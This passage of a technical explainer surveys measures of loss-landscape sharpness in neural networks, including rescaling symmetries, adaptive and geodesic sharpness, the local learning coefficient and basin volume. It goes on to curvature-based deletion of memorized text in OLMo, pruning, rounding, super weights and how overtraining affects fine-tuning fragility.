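Sharpness also depends on how many examples the loss is averaged over. Foret and colleagues found it useful to compute the worst perturbation separately for small groups of $m$ training examples, a variant they call $m$-sharpness. In the earlier example, a million prompts each have a private direction with curvature 100 and share one direction with curvature 1. In a group of $m$ prompts, each private direction has curvature $100/m$, so the largest eigenvalue is 100 for single prompts, 10 for groups of ten, and 1 for groups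 of 100 or more. With small groups, $m$-sharpness averages the effects of many different perturbations, and no single change to the weights does that much damage to all the groups at once.

### Rescaling a network without changing it

Take a model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and train it to output 1 when the input is 1. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both have a loss of zero, and they give the same output for every input. At either point, the Hessian is

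$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & w_1 w_2 \\ w_1 w_2 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its only nonzero eigenvalue is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and 100.01 at $(10, 0.1)$. The other measures change about as much:

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Expected rise, noise of 0.1 per weight | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| Maximum rise within a ball of radius 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |

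*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised this objection for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so dividing the next layer's weights by 10 keeps the network's function the same. With a suitable factor in place of 10, this rescaling can turn any minimum with a nonzero Hessian into an equivalent one whose largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds any chosen number. In deeper networks, shrinking the weights of every layer but one and enlarging that layer's weights to compensate can make most of the nonzero eigenvalues large together, if that layer has few enough parameters. Counting large eigenvalues instead of taking only the largest therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

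For maximum rise, they used the same trick to bring one layer's weights close to zero. A ball of radius 0.1 around $(10, 0.1)$ contains $(10, 0)$, where the model outputs zero for every input. Every such network has an equivalent version this close to a point where the output no longer depends on the input.

The objection is strongest against using sharpness to predict performance on new data, because the two versions perform identically on any data. It is weaker against using sharpness to measure fragility, because noise of 0.1 on each weight does more damage at $(10, 0.1)$ than at the other point. Not every disturbance does, however. Rounding to the 16-bit format mentioned in the previous section changes each weight by at most about 0.4% of its value, which raises the loss by at most about 0.00003 at either point.

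Gradient descent also cannot settle at some of these versions. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies a small displacement along the sharp direction by 0.8 at $(1, 1)$ but by −9 at $(10, 0.1)$, so the displacement grows at the second point. Someone could still edit a trained model's weights to reach that point.

### Scaling each perturbation by its weight

Adaptive sharpness allows each weight to change in proportion to its own size. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define it as the maximum rise over perturbations $\delta_i = |w_i|\, u_i$, where the list $u$ has length at most $\rho$. The curvature matrix for $u$ is the Hessian with each entry $H_{ij}$ multiplied by $|w_i||w_j|$. In the two-weight model, this matrix is

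$$\begin{pmatrix} w_1^2 w_2^2 & w_1^2 w_2^2 \\ w_1^2 w_2^2 & w_1^2 w_2^2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

at both points, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 in both. The maximum rise for $\rho = 0.1$ is also 0.011 in both.

Kwon and colleagues prove that this works whenever the scaling rule changes by the same factors as the weights. Scaling by each weight's size or each convolutional filter's norm meets this condition, but scaling by a whole layer's norm does not. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with one incoming weight of 1, and we multiply the first weight by 10 and compensate in the next layer. The layer's norm rises by a factor of 7.1, so both weights get 7.1 times as much noise, when the first should get 10 times as much and the second should get the same as before. Comparisons that use layer-normalized noise are therefore still open to the rescaling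 objection.

The elementwise rule never perturbs a weight that is exactly zero, so adaptive sharpness misses any damage that would come from giving an unused connection a nonzero weight. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each $|w_i|$ for numerical stability, which lets these weights move slightly but makes the invariance only approximate.

Andriushchenko and colleagues note another problem with adaptive sharpness. It shrinks toward zero as a classifier that already gets every training example right becomes more confident. In a one-weight classifier whose log-odds for the right answer are 5, the adaptive curvature is 0.17. Doubling the weight raises the log-odds to 10 and lowers the curvature to 0.0045 without changing any predicted label. One remedy is to divide the output scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss, but this also hides changes in confidence, which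 matter for a language model that samples its answers.

### Symmetries in transformers

Attention layers have more ways to change their weights without changing their function. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and its attention pattern depends only on the dot products between queries and keys. In the original design, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by the transpose of its inverse leaves these dot products unchanged. For vectors with 128 entries, this gives a 16,384-dimensional family of equivalent weights for each head. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a second family of the same kind for the value and output matrices, which determine what a head passes on.

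Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that elementwise scaling handles the main symmetries of vision transformers because these symmetries are all multiplications by a constant. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) object in *Hide & Seek* that this leaves out matrices that mix the entries of a vector.

Elementwise scaling removes the dependence on rescaling but introduces a dependence on rotation, which ordinary sharpness doesn't have. Suppose a query is $q = (1, 0)$ and a key is $k = (1, 0)$, where all four numbers are weights and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(q \cdot k - 1)^2$. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each into $(0.71, 0.71)$ and leaves the dot product at 1. The ordinary largest eigenvalue, $\|q\|^2 + \|k\|^2$, is 2 before and after. The adaptive version, which uses elementwise scaling, falls from 2 to 1. If the vectors have 128 entries and we rotate them until all entries are equal,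 it falls to 0.016.

Da Silva and colleagues propose a more general fix, geodesic sharpness. They treat all equivalent weight settings as a single point and measure a perturbation with a rule that gives the same length at every equivalent setting. They replace straight lines with geodesics, the locally shortest paths under this rule. These paths usually have to be approximated. A first-order approximation reproduces the existing adaptive measures, but the higher-order terms were crucial for recovering a correlation with performance on new data.

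Newer architectures have different symmetries. Many language models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of entries in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) explains that, with these embeddings, the only query-key changes that leave attention scores unchanged at every position are a rotation and a rescaling within each pair. For queries and keys with 128 entries, this shrinks the family of symmetries from 16,384 dimensions to 128.

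*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) reports that the value-output family doesn't depend on how the model encodes positions. The paper also lists an exact rescaling in the feed-forward blocks of Llama-style models. Elementwise scaling corrects for that rescaling and for rescaled queries and keys, but not for the rotations within pairs or for most of the value-output family. A sharpness comparison between two current language models can therefore still depend on arbitrary details of how each model represents its function.

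### Sharpness depends on how length is measured

Behind all these fixes is a choice about what counts as an equally large change. A common form is $\|\delta\|_P^2 = \delta^\top P\, \delta$, where $P$ is a matrix with positive eigenvalues. The curvature along $v$ per unit of squared length is then

$$\frac{v^\top M v}{v^\top P v}$$

Ordinary length uses the identity matrix for $P$. Elementwise adaptive sharpness uses a diagonal matrix with entries $1/w_i^2$. We can make any direction with positive curvature the sharpest by making $P$ small enough along it. A direction's sharpness therefore depends on how we choose to measure length.

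An optimizer implies such a choice. Plain gradient descent takes the steepest step under ordinary length. Adam divides each weight's step by the root-mean-square size of that weight's gradients, and these sizes form the diagonal of $P$. If noise in the data keeps the typical prediction error at 1 in the two-weight model, the typical gradient is $w_2$ for the first weight and $w_1$ for the second.

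| Diagonal of $P$ | Matching kind of change | Largest curvature at (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,\ 1$ | Equal noise on every weight; plain gradient descent | 2 | 100.01 |
| $w_2,\ w_1$ | Adam | 2 | 10.1 |
| $w_2^2,\ w_1^2$ | Steps divided by the mean squared gradient | 2 | 2 |
| $1/w_1^2,\ 1/w_2^2$ | Noise proportional to each weight | 2 | 2 |

Adam removes only part of the difference, because dividing by the gradient's size corrects for half of the rescaling on a logarithmic scale. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) argues more generally that no standard optimizer treats rescaled but equivalent transformers alike. Multiplying a matrix by a constant divides its gradient by the same constant, and converting Adam's running averages to match doesn't remove the remaining difference because the learning rate stays the same. In the paper's experiments, the harm from an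 imposed rescaling largely disappeared after the weights were rebalanced. Two copies of a model can therefore behave identically and still respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

Another natural choice is to measure length by the change in the model's outputs, with $P = F$. When $M$ is also the Fisher matrix, every direction that changes the outputs has a curvature of 1, so curvature no longer ranks these directions. Directions that only move between equivalent weights have zero length, so a perturbation along them can be arbitrarily large. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, deal with this by using ordinary length to separate a step into a part that moves between equivalent weights and a part perpendicular to it.

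Parts of this choice are easy to make by accident. LoRA, for example, builds its low-rank weight change as a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EFlat-LoRA*, warn that perturbing $A$ and $B$ separately gives a different worst case than perturbing the full weight matrix. The difference is extreme at the start of training, when $B$ is zero and changing $A$ alone has no effect. *EFlat-LoRA* instead estimates the worst perturbation of the full matrix and converts it into a change in $B$. But a change in $B$ can only produce weight changes whose rows are combinations of the rows of $A$, so any part of the worst perturbation outside that span is lost.

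Some measures avoid the rescaling problem by covering fewer directions, so they cannot reveal sharp directions outside those they cover. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, use two of these measures. The Fisher–Rao norm is based on $\theta^\top F \theta$, the effect of moving in a single direction, which scales all the weights up or down together. Relative flatness, as they compute it, uses only the weights between the network's last features and its output.

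### When the second derivative vanishes

The loss $w^4$ has a second derivative of zero at its minimum, so the largest eigenvalue and trace of its Hessian are both zero, as they would be for a constant loss. Yet a step of length 2 from the minimum raises $w^4$ by 16 and $w^2$ by only 4. A step of 0.1 raises $w^4$ by 0.0001 and $w^2$ by 0.01. Measures with a finite radius are nonzero for $w^4$. Its maximum rise within a radius $\rho$ is $\rho^4$, and its expected rise under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\rho$ is $3\rho^4$.

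The same thing happens in a network that outputs $w_1 w_2$ when the correct answer is 0 and both weights are zero. Its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2} w_1^2 w_2^2$, and its Hessian is zero at that point. The Fisher matrix is also zero, because changing either weight alone doesn't affect the output. All directions therefore look equally harmless by any curvature measure. But moving both weights by 2 raises the loss to 8, while moving only one leaves it at 0.

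### The local learning coefficient

A different approach measures how much of weight space has a low loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For the loss $w^2$, these are the weights between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $V = 2\epsilon^{1/2}$. For $w^4$, $V = 2\epsilon^{1/4}$. Dividing $\epsilon$ by 100 shrinks the first interval tenfold but the second only about 3.2-fold.

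Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use the exponent as a measure of complexity. Their local learning coefficient (LLC) is the number $\lambda$ in

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\, \epsilon^{\lambda} (-\log \epsilon)^{m-1} \quad \text{as } \epsilon \to 0$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number, usually 1 in simple examples. The LLC is $1/2$ for $w^2$ and $1/4$ for $w^4$. A minimum that curves upward in all $d$ directions has an LLC of $d/2$, so $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ has an LLC of 1. Halving an already small $\epsilon$ takes about $\lambda$ more bits to specify the low-loss region.

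Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of variables leave the LLC unchanged, which answers the rescaling objection. In the two-weight model, the low-loss region is a thin strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The strip is narrower at $(10, 0.1)$ than at $(1, 1)$, which changes the constant $c$, but the LLC is $1/2$ at both points.

However, the LLC does not measure steepness. It is closer to a count of the directions that affect the loss than to a measure of how strongly they affect it. For example, the losses $w^2$ and $1{,}000{,}000\, w^2$ have the same LLC, although the same step away from the minimum raises the second a million times as much.

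The LLC also depends on the size of the neighborhood around the point. Take the loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ at the point $(0, 1)$. Within a small radius, only the factor $w_1^2$ reaches zero, and the LLC is $1/2$. A radius above 1 includes points where $w_2 = 0$, and the LLC falls to $1/4$. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that a larger radius can never raise the LLC, because the lowest local value in the region determines it.

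To estimate the LLC, Lau and colleagues let the weights wander around the trained point through gradient steps with added noise. With $N$ training examples, a given $\theta'$ turns up with a probability density proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{N}{\ln N}\, L(\theta') - \tfrac{\gamma}{2} \|\theta' - \theta\|^2\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ controls how strongly the samples stay close. The estimate is $N/\ln N$ times the average rise in loss over the samples. This is again an expected rise under noise, but the noise spreads further in flatter directions. If $\gamma$ is negligible, a quadratic direction contributes exactly $1/2$, however steep it is, and a $w^4$ direction contributes $1/4$.

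With $\gamma$ included, a quadratic direction with curvature $h$ contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}\, h/(h + \tau)$, where $\tau = \gamma \ln N / N$. Each direction much sharper than $\tau$ adds about $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and much flatter ones add almost nothing. If the spectrum has no clear gap, the estimate depends heavily on $\tau$. In a model with 168 million weights and eigenvalues $\lambda_i = c/i$, setting $\tau$ equal to the 13,000th eigenvalue gives an estimate of about 62,000, and lowering $\tau$ tenfold gives about 470,000. The estimates are therefore easier to interpret as comparisons between checkpoints with the same settings than as absolute counts. The method also assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum. If the samples have lower loss than the trained weights, the estimate can be negative.

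### Basin volume

Using ordinary volume instead of its exponent is a problem for ReLU networks, because the low-loss region around any nontrivial minimum is infinitely large, as Dinh and colleagues prove. In the two-weight model, the width of the low-loss strip shrinks only in proportion to $1/w_1$ as $w_1$ grows, so its total area is infinite.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) get a finite answer by weighting each point by its probability under the distribution used to initialize the weights. They also define the region by KL divergence from the trained model instead of by loss, so the trained weights are always at the minimum of the divergence. The region contains the points reachable in a straight line from the trained weights without the divergence exceeding a cutoff, usually 0.01. For Pythia-31M, a small language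 model, they estimate that a random initialization has a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of landing in this region, or about 12 factors of ten per weight.

Their basic method measures the distance $r$ to the edge of the region in random directions and averages $r^n$. This gives the right volume on average, but almost every individual estimate is far too small. The million-weight example from the previous section, with ten eigenvalues of 100 and the rest 0.001, shows why. A random direction has about the average curvature, 0.002, while nearly all eigenvectors have half that, so the random distance is too short by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$. Raised to the millionth power, this becomes an error of a factor of about $10^{150{,}000}$. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often, using the gradient sizes that Adam has already recorded. They don't know how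 much error remains.

Even an exact volume would be a poor measure of damage in the worst direction. In the same example, raising the ten sharp eigenvalues from 100 to 10,000 makes worst-case damage 100 times as large and shrinks the volume by a factor of $10^{10}$. Raising all the other eigenvalues by 0.005% would shrink the volume slightly more, with almost no effect on damage.

For Pythia-31M, the estimated volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power $n/2$, as it would if every direction were quadratic. LLC estimates for neural networks are well below this. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from using KL divergence or from weighting by initial probability. The sampling could also cause it. If half of the directions were quadratic and half were quartic ($w^4$), the true exponent would be $3n/8$. But nearly every random direction has components of both kinds, and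 the quadratic ones dominate for short steps, so the estimated exponent would still be $n/2$.

### Equal sharpness, different directions

Each of these measures can describe a single behavior if it is computed on data chosen for that behavior. Scherlis and Belrose suggest computing the volume for a narrow set of prompts, such as mathematics problems. Most published sharpness values are instead computed from the whole training loss, which averages over behaviors.

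Suppose two models have two weights each. In both, the curvature matrix for mathematics has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix for safety is the same in model A, but in model B the two diagonal entries are swapped. Each behavior in each model has a largest eigenvalue of 100, a trace of 101 and an LLC of 1. In the quadratic approximation, the volumes and the rises within any radius also match. Yet a step of 0.1 along the first axis raises the safety loss by 0.5 in model A and by 0.005 in model B.

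Averaging the two behaviors hides even more about model B. Its combined matrix has 50.5 in both diagonal entries, so the average loss rises equally fast in every direction, although each behavior is 100 times as sensitive along one axis as along the other. To tell the models apart, we need the eigenvectors, or at least the curvature of each behavior along the other's sharpest direction.

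## Which directions carry which capabilities

Researchers can test what a set of directions does by deleting the part of the weights along them and seeing which abilities the model loses. Merullo and colleagues did this with OLMo-2-7B, a language model whose public training data let them check which passages it had memorized. After they deleted the low-curvature part of the weights in a few layers, the model could recite hardly any memorized text and lost a third of its score on math word problems, but it did about as well as before on most logic puzzles.

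### Deleting the low-curvature components

The method uses the K-FAC approximation to the Fisher matrix and has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix $W$, compute K-FAC's two covariance matrices, $A$ for the activations and $B$ for the gradients.
2. Find the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $B$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Each pair gives a weight-space direction $u_i v_j^\top$, whose estimated curvature is $\lambda_i \mu_j$.
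3. Rewrite the weights as a sum of these components, $W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$, with $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$. So far the model is unchanged.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they hold 60% of the total, and set every other $C_{ij}$ to zero.

The small layer in the K-FAC example had curvatures of 0.5, 0.18, 0.125 and 0.045. The first is 59% of the total, just under the threshold, so the edit would keep the first two components and delete the other two. Each component in that example was a single weight, but in a real layer it is a pattern across the whole matrix.

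Merullo and colleagues edited two matrices in the feed-forward block of layers 23 to 25 of a 32-layer model. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 64 tokens of it, produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested the edited model on historical quotations, which they had not used to tune the edit.

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized web passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
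| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 63% |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Following directions (Navigate) | 70.8% | 62.4% | 88% |
| TriviaQA with the source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
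| Logical deduction with five objects | 40.4% | 40.4% | 100% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same solution as the original up to the last sum, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The edited model also lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Its accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while its accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed.

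Merullo and colleagues describe a spectrum from memorization to reasoning, and the results broadly support that. But performance on counting objects, which is not recitation, fell as much as performance on the word problems. The gain on Boolean expressions was 12 questions out of 250, which could be due to chance.

Perplexity on ordinary text, the exponential of the average log-likelihood loss per token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. A comparison with BalancedSubnet, a method that uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to switch off, suggests that general damage of this size is not enough to ruin arithmetic. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, but kept the word-problem score at 61.0%. The model could still recite 60% of the quotations after BalancedSubnet was applied.

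A second comparison is less favorable to the curvature explanation. Truncating a weight matrix's singular value decomposition (SVD) deletes the components that contribute least to the matrix itself, without measuring curvature. On the 7B model, this worked about as well as the curvature edit, leaving 3.0% of the web passages and 17.5% of the quotations at a perplexity of 22.5. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the 1B model, where it left 27.7% of the quotations and SVD left 39.6%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest singular vectors may happen to align with the main directions of the activations. Their benchmark tables omit the SVD edit, so it might have reduced arithmetic performance just as much.

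Evidence from the unedited model avoids this problem. At layer 22, memorized text activated the bottom half of the curvature components 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, and it activated the top tenth less strongly.

### Why deleting a flat component can do harm

Deleting a component can raise the loss even if its direction is fairly flat, because deletion moves the weights by the component's full length $|C_{ij}|$. Under the quadratic approximation, the loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2} C_{ij}^2 \lambda_i \mu_j$, where $\lambda_i \mu_j$ is the curvature. Deleting a component with curvature 0.125 and coefficient 3 therefore raises the loss by about 0.56, while deleting one with curvature 0.5 and coefficient 1 raises it by 0.25. The edit ranks components by curvature alone, so it would delete the first and keep the second.

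The edit also deletes many components, which together hold up to 40% of the estimated curvature because the edit keeps only 60%. If all the coefficients were the same size, the approximation would predict that deleting these components does up to 40% as much damage as deleting the entire matrix.

The approximation may not hold for steps this long. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* that the Fisher matrix describes only the region near the trained weights, while this kind of edit can move the weights far away. They leave open why the edit works as well as it does.

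Averaging over data also hides directions that matter to only a few prompts. In the earlier example with a million prompts, a step of 0.1 along one prompt's private direction changed that prompt's output by a KL of 0.5 but barely changed the average. If the weights extend 0.1 along every private direction, deleting all these components changes every prompt's output by a KL of 0.5. Arithmetic could depend on narrow directions like these, either because the model has memorized individual sums or because exact calculation needs specialized machinery. Merullo and colleagues say their results do not show which explanation is right.

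Bernstein and colleagues tested the averaging explanation in networks small enough to compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. They trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, which it could only memorize. Then they kept only the part of one layer's weights along the top Fisher eigenvectors. In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for nearly full accuracy on photographs, but accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more eigenvectors.

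The results also depended on which data was used to compute the Fisher matrix. In a second classifier, trained with 10% of its labels wrong, the top eigenvectors of a late layer separated true labels from memorized wrong ones much better when the matrix was computed only from correctly labeled images.

The sharpest directions for one noise image also affected other noise images. Deleting the nine sharpest directions for a single noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%. Doing the same for a photograph left accuracy on the training photographs at 99.8%.

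Some flat directions hold weak but useful features. In a linear model that Bernstein and colleagues solved exactly, a real feature with too little variance can't be distinguished from the noise, so deleting the noise also deletes the feature. Deleting some directions helped only when many training labels were wrong. So we can't tell from low curvature alone whether a component is useless.

### Pruning and rounding

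Pruning sets weights to zero to make a model smaller, and quantization rounds them to a few allowed values. Developers routinely use both, and both move the weights a long way. Curvature has guided pruning since 1989, when LeCun, Denker and Solla proposed in *Optimal Brain Damage* to delete the weights with the smallest $\tfrac{1}{2} h w^2$, where $w$ is the weight and $h$ the curvature along it. This is the damage formula above, applied to individual weights.

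Hassibi, Stork and Wolff later added a correction in *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed one. In the first section's two-weight model, which training left at $(5, 5)$, setting the first weight to zero raises the loss by 25.25. If the second weight also moves to 9.9, the loss rises by only 0.99, because the combined step is almost along the flat direction.

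The same idea applies to rounding. Suppose the correct sum in that model is 10.8, so training ends at $(5.4, 5.4)$, and we can store only whole numbers. Rounding each weight to the nearest whole number gives $(5, 5)$ and a loss of 0.64. Rounding the first weight up instead moves the weights further but gives $(6, 5)$ and a loss of only 0.05.

GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues introduced in 2022, rounds the weights in each layer of a language model column by column, adjusting the remaining columns to keep the layer's outputs close to the original. Apart from a constant factor, its curvature matrix is K-FAC's $A$, without the gradient matrix $B$. GPTQ therefore accounts for how strongly a weight affects the layer's output, but not for how much that output affects the rest of the model.

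Rounding errors are large compared with the basins that Chen and colleagues measured. While training Llama-3-1B for low precision, Li and colleagues found rounding errors of 16% of the weights' norm at four bits and 70% at one bit. If a typical weight is 0.02, these errors are about 0.003 and 0.014 per weight. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score dropped only slightly with random noise of 0.0025 but fell to zero at 0.006. The comparison is rough, since the models differ and rounding errors are not exactly random, but it fits Li and colleagues' remark that rounding after training works much less well below four bits.

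#### A single critical weight

In the most extreme case, a network's capabilities depend on a direction that changes just one weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues set one weight of Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell to the level of guessing. Setting thousands of other unusually large weights to zero lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points.

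"The Super Weight in Large Language Models" locates individual parameters, called super weights, with a single pass through the model by looking for one enormous activation that persists through the later layers. A super weight helps produce that activation, so deleting the weight, unlike removing a private direction, disturbs the model's output on nearly every input.

Random-noise tests can miss this weakness because noise spread over billions of weights moves each one only slightly, even when the total step is long. Deleting a single weight changes it by its full value and leaves the others alone. A network can therefore sit in a wide basin, or survive pruning that happens to spare a critical weight, and still depend on that weight. Yu and colleagues found that simple rounding worked much better when they kept the super weight at full precision.

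### Protecting old abilities with the Fisher matrix

If curvature shows which directions an ability needs, later training can avoid them. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017), is the origin of this approach. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. The method adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

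$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_{ii}\, (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the vector of weights after training on the old task, $F_{ii}$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of the old task's Fisher matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, most strongly for the weights to which the old task is most sensitive.

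In the two-weight model, the diagonal gives every direction the same curvature. The springs would therefore be too weak to stop the weights from moving together, which is harmful, and would block them from moving in opposite directions, which is nearly harmless and might be needed for the new task.

The protection also covers only the capabilities that the old data use. A Fisher matrix computed from ordinary text would probably give little weight to the narrow directions used to recall rare facts, for the same reason that Merullo and colleagues' edit deleted them.

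### Does longer pretraining make a model more fragile?

The amount of pretraining affects sensitivity too. For *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, J. M. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added Gaussian noise, scaled in each part of the network to match the initial random weights.

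For noise of a given size, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of training tokens. The original models kept improving, so the perturbed models first got better with more training and then got worse. With larger noise, the decline began earlier. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each new task removed the decline on some datasets but not others.

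Their theory uses a network that multiplies two weight matrices and learns the strongest patterns in its data first. A version with two weights shows why this leads to fragility. The network outputs $w_1 w_2$, and the correct answer is $s$, the strength of the pattern. Before learning, both weights are zero and the squared error is $s^2$. After learning, both are $\sqrt{s}$ and the error is zero, but noise with variance $\gamma^2$ on each weight adds $2\gamma^2 s$ more expected error than it did before. With $\gamma = 0.3$, learning a pattern of strength 1 removes an error of 1 and adds 0.18 from noise. Learning one of strength 0.1 removes only 0.01 and adds 0.018. Late in training only weak patterns are left to learn, so learning each one makes the clean model slightly better and the noisy one worse.

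The same thing happened in OLMo-1B, a model that people use. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on the instruction-following test AlpacaEval than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. It scored roughly the same as the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion. A 7B OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. J. M. Springer and colleagues placed the 1B model's turning point at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per weight. If the turning point depends on that ratio, a 7B model would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens.

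#### The conflict with widening basins

Chen and colleagues report instead that basins gradually widen during pretraining, and they suggest that overtraining may make models more robust to later fine-tuning. They add noise of the same scale to every weight, while J. M. Springer and colleagues scale the noise by the initial weights. This difference changes how much each layer contributes, but it seems unlikely to reverse the trend by itself, because both scales stay fixed during training.

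The difference between a benchmark score and a smooth loss may better explain the disagreement. Suppose that early in training the log-odds of a right answer are 1 and fall by 1 per unit of noise, and that later they start at 3 and fall by 2.5 per unit. One unit of noise raises the log-likelihood loss by 0.38 early in training and by 0.43 later, so the model has become more sensitive as measured by the loss. But the answer flips after 1 unit of noise early in training and after 1.2 units later, so the basin has become wider as measured by the benchmark. Both groups can therefore be right about their own measure. The obvious test would be to plot both measures for the same series of checkpoints, which nobody seems to have done.

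#### Tokens or the learning rate?

The public OLMo-1B checkpoints come from a single training run in which the learning rate kept falling, so later checkpoints had both seen more tokens and reached a lower learning rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured how far random noise moved the output distributions of five language models during pretraining. They argue that the falling learning rate is the main cause of rising sensitivity to noise. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run. Their sensitivity stayed flat during that phase and rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall. From the same point, SmolLM3 also forgot more during fine-tuning. This would be expected at the edge of stability, where a lower learning rate allows higher curvature.

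Rofin and colleagues do not claim causation. J. M. Springer and colleagues' small models are harder to explain this way, because the learning rate fell to zero in all of them, regardless of token count. But longer runs also spent longer at low learning rates, so these results don't separate the effect of token count from that of time at a low learning rate. On their cosine schedule, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for the last fifth of training, which is about 0.8 billion tokens in the shortest run and 26 billion in the longest.

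Directly changing the learning-rate schedule gives stronger evidence. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1B and 8B models with and without learning-rate decay. The 8B model without decay had a validation loss 0.127 higher than the best alternative, but after fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points higher than the best model with decay. The 1B model's advantage was only 0.3 points. The models without decay were also in flatter regions of the loss landscape.

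Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* that ordinary training makes small models more sensitive as the token count grows. The replication is not fully independent, because J. M. Springer and two others worked on both this paper and the overtraining paper. The new paper adds a remedy, training with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which cut forgetting by 80% when a 60-million-weight model learned to write code, with success on the new task held equal. SAM also improved results when added to elastic weight consolidation.

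The benefit extended to rounding the weights, which involves no new data. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more with SAM. Compared with the standard recipe, this led to 40% less performance loss when the weights were rounded to four bits and 31% less forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics. A flatter region thus seems to help against both rounding errors and fine-tuning steps, even though these point in quite different directions.

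Sensitivity may not rise smoothly, either. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports that it varied sevenfold during pretraining, peaking in short windows, while the loss fell smoothly. That study perturbs a checkpoint and then continues training, so it measures how far two runs drift apart rather than the immediate damage. A perturbation of $10^{-5}$ at step 2,000 changed 28 of 200 answers on a physical-reasoning test but left accuracy at 56.0%. The same perturbation at step 4,000 changed no answers.

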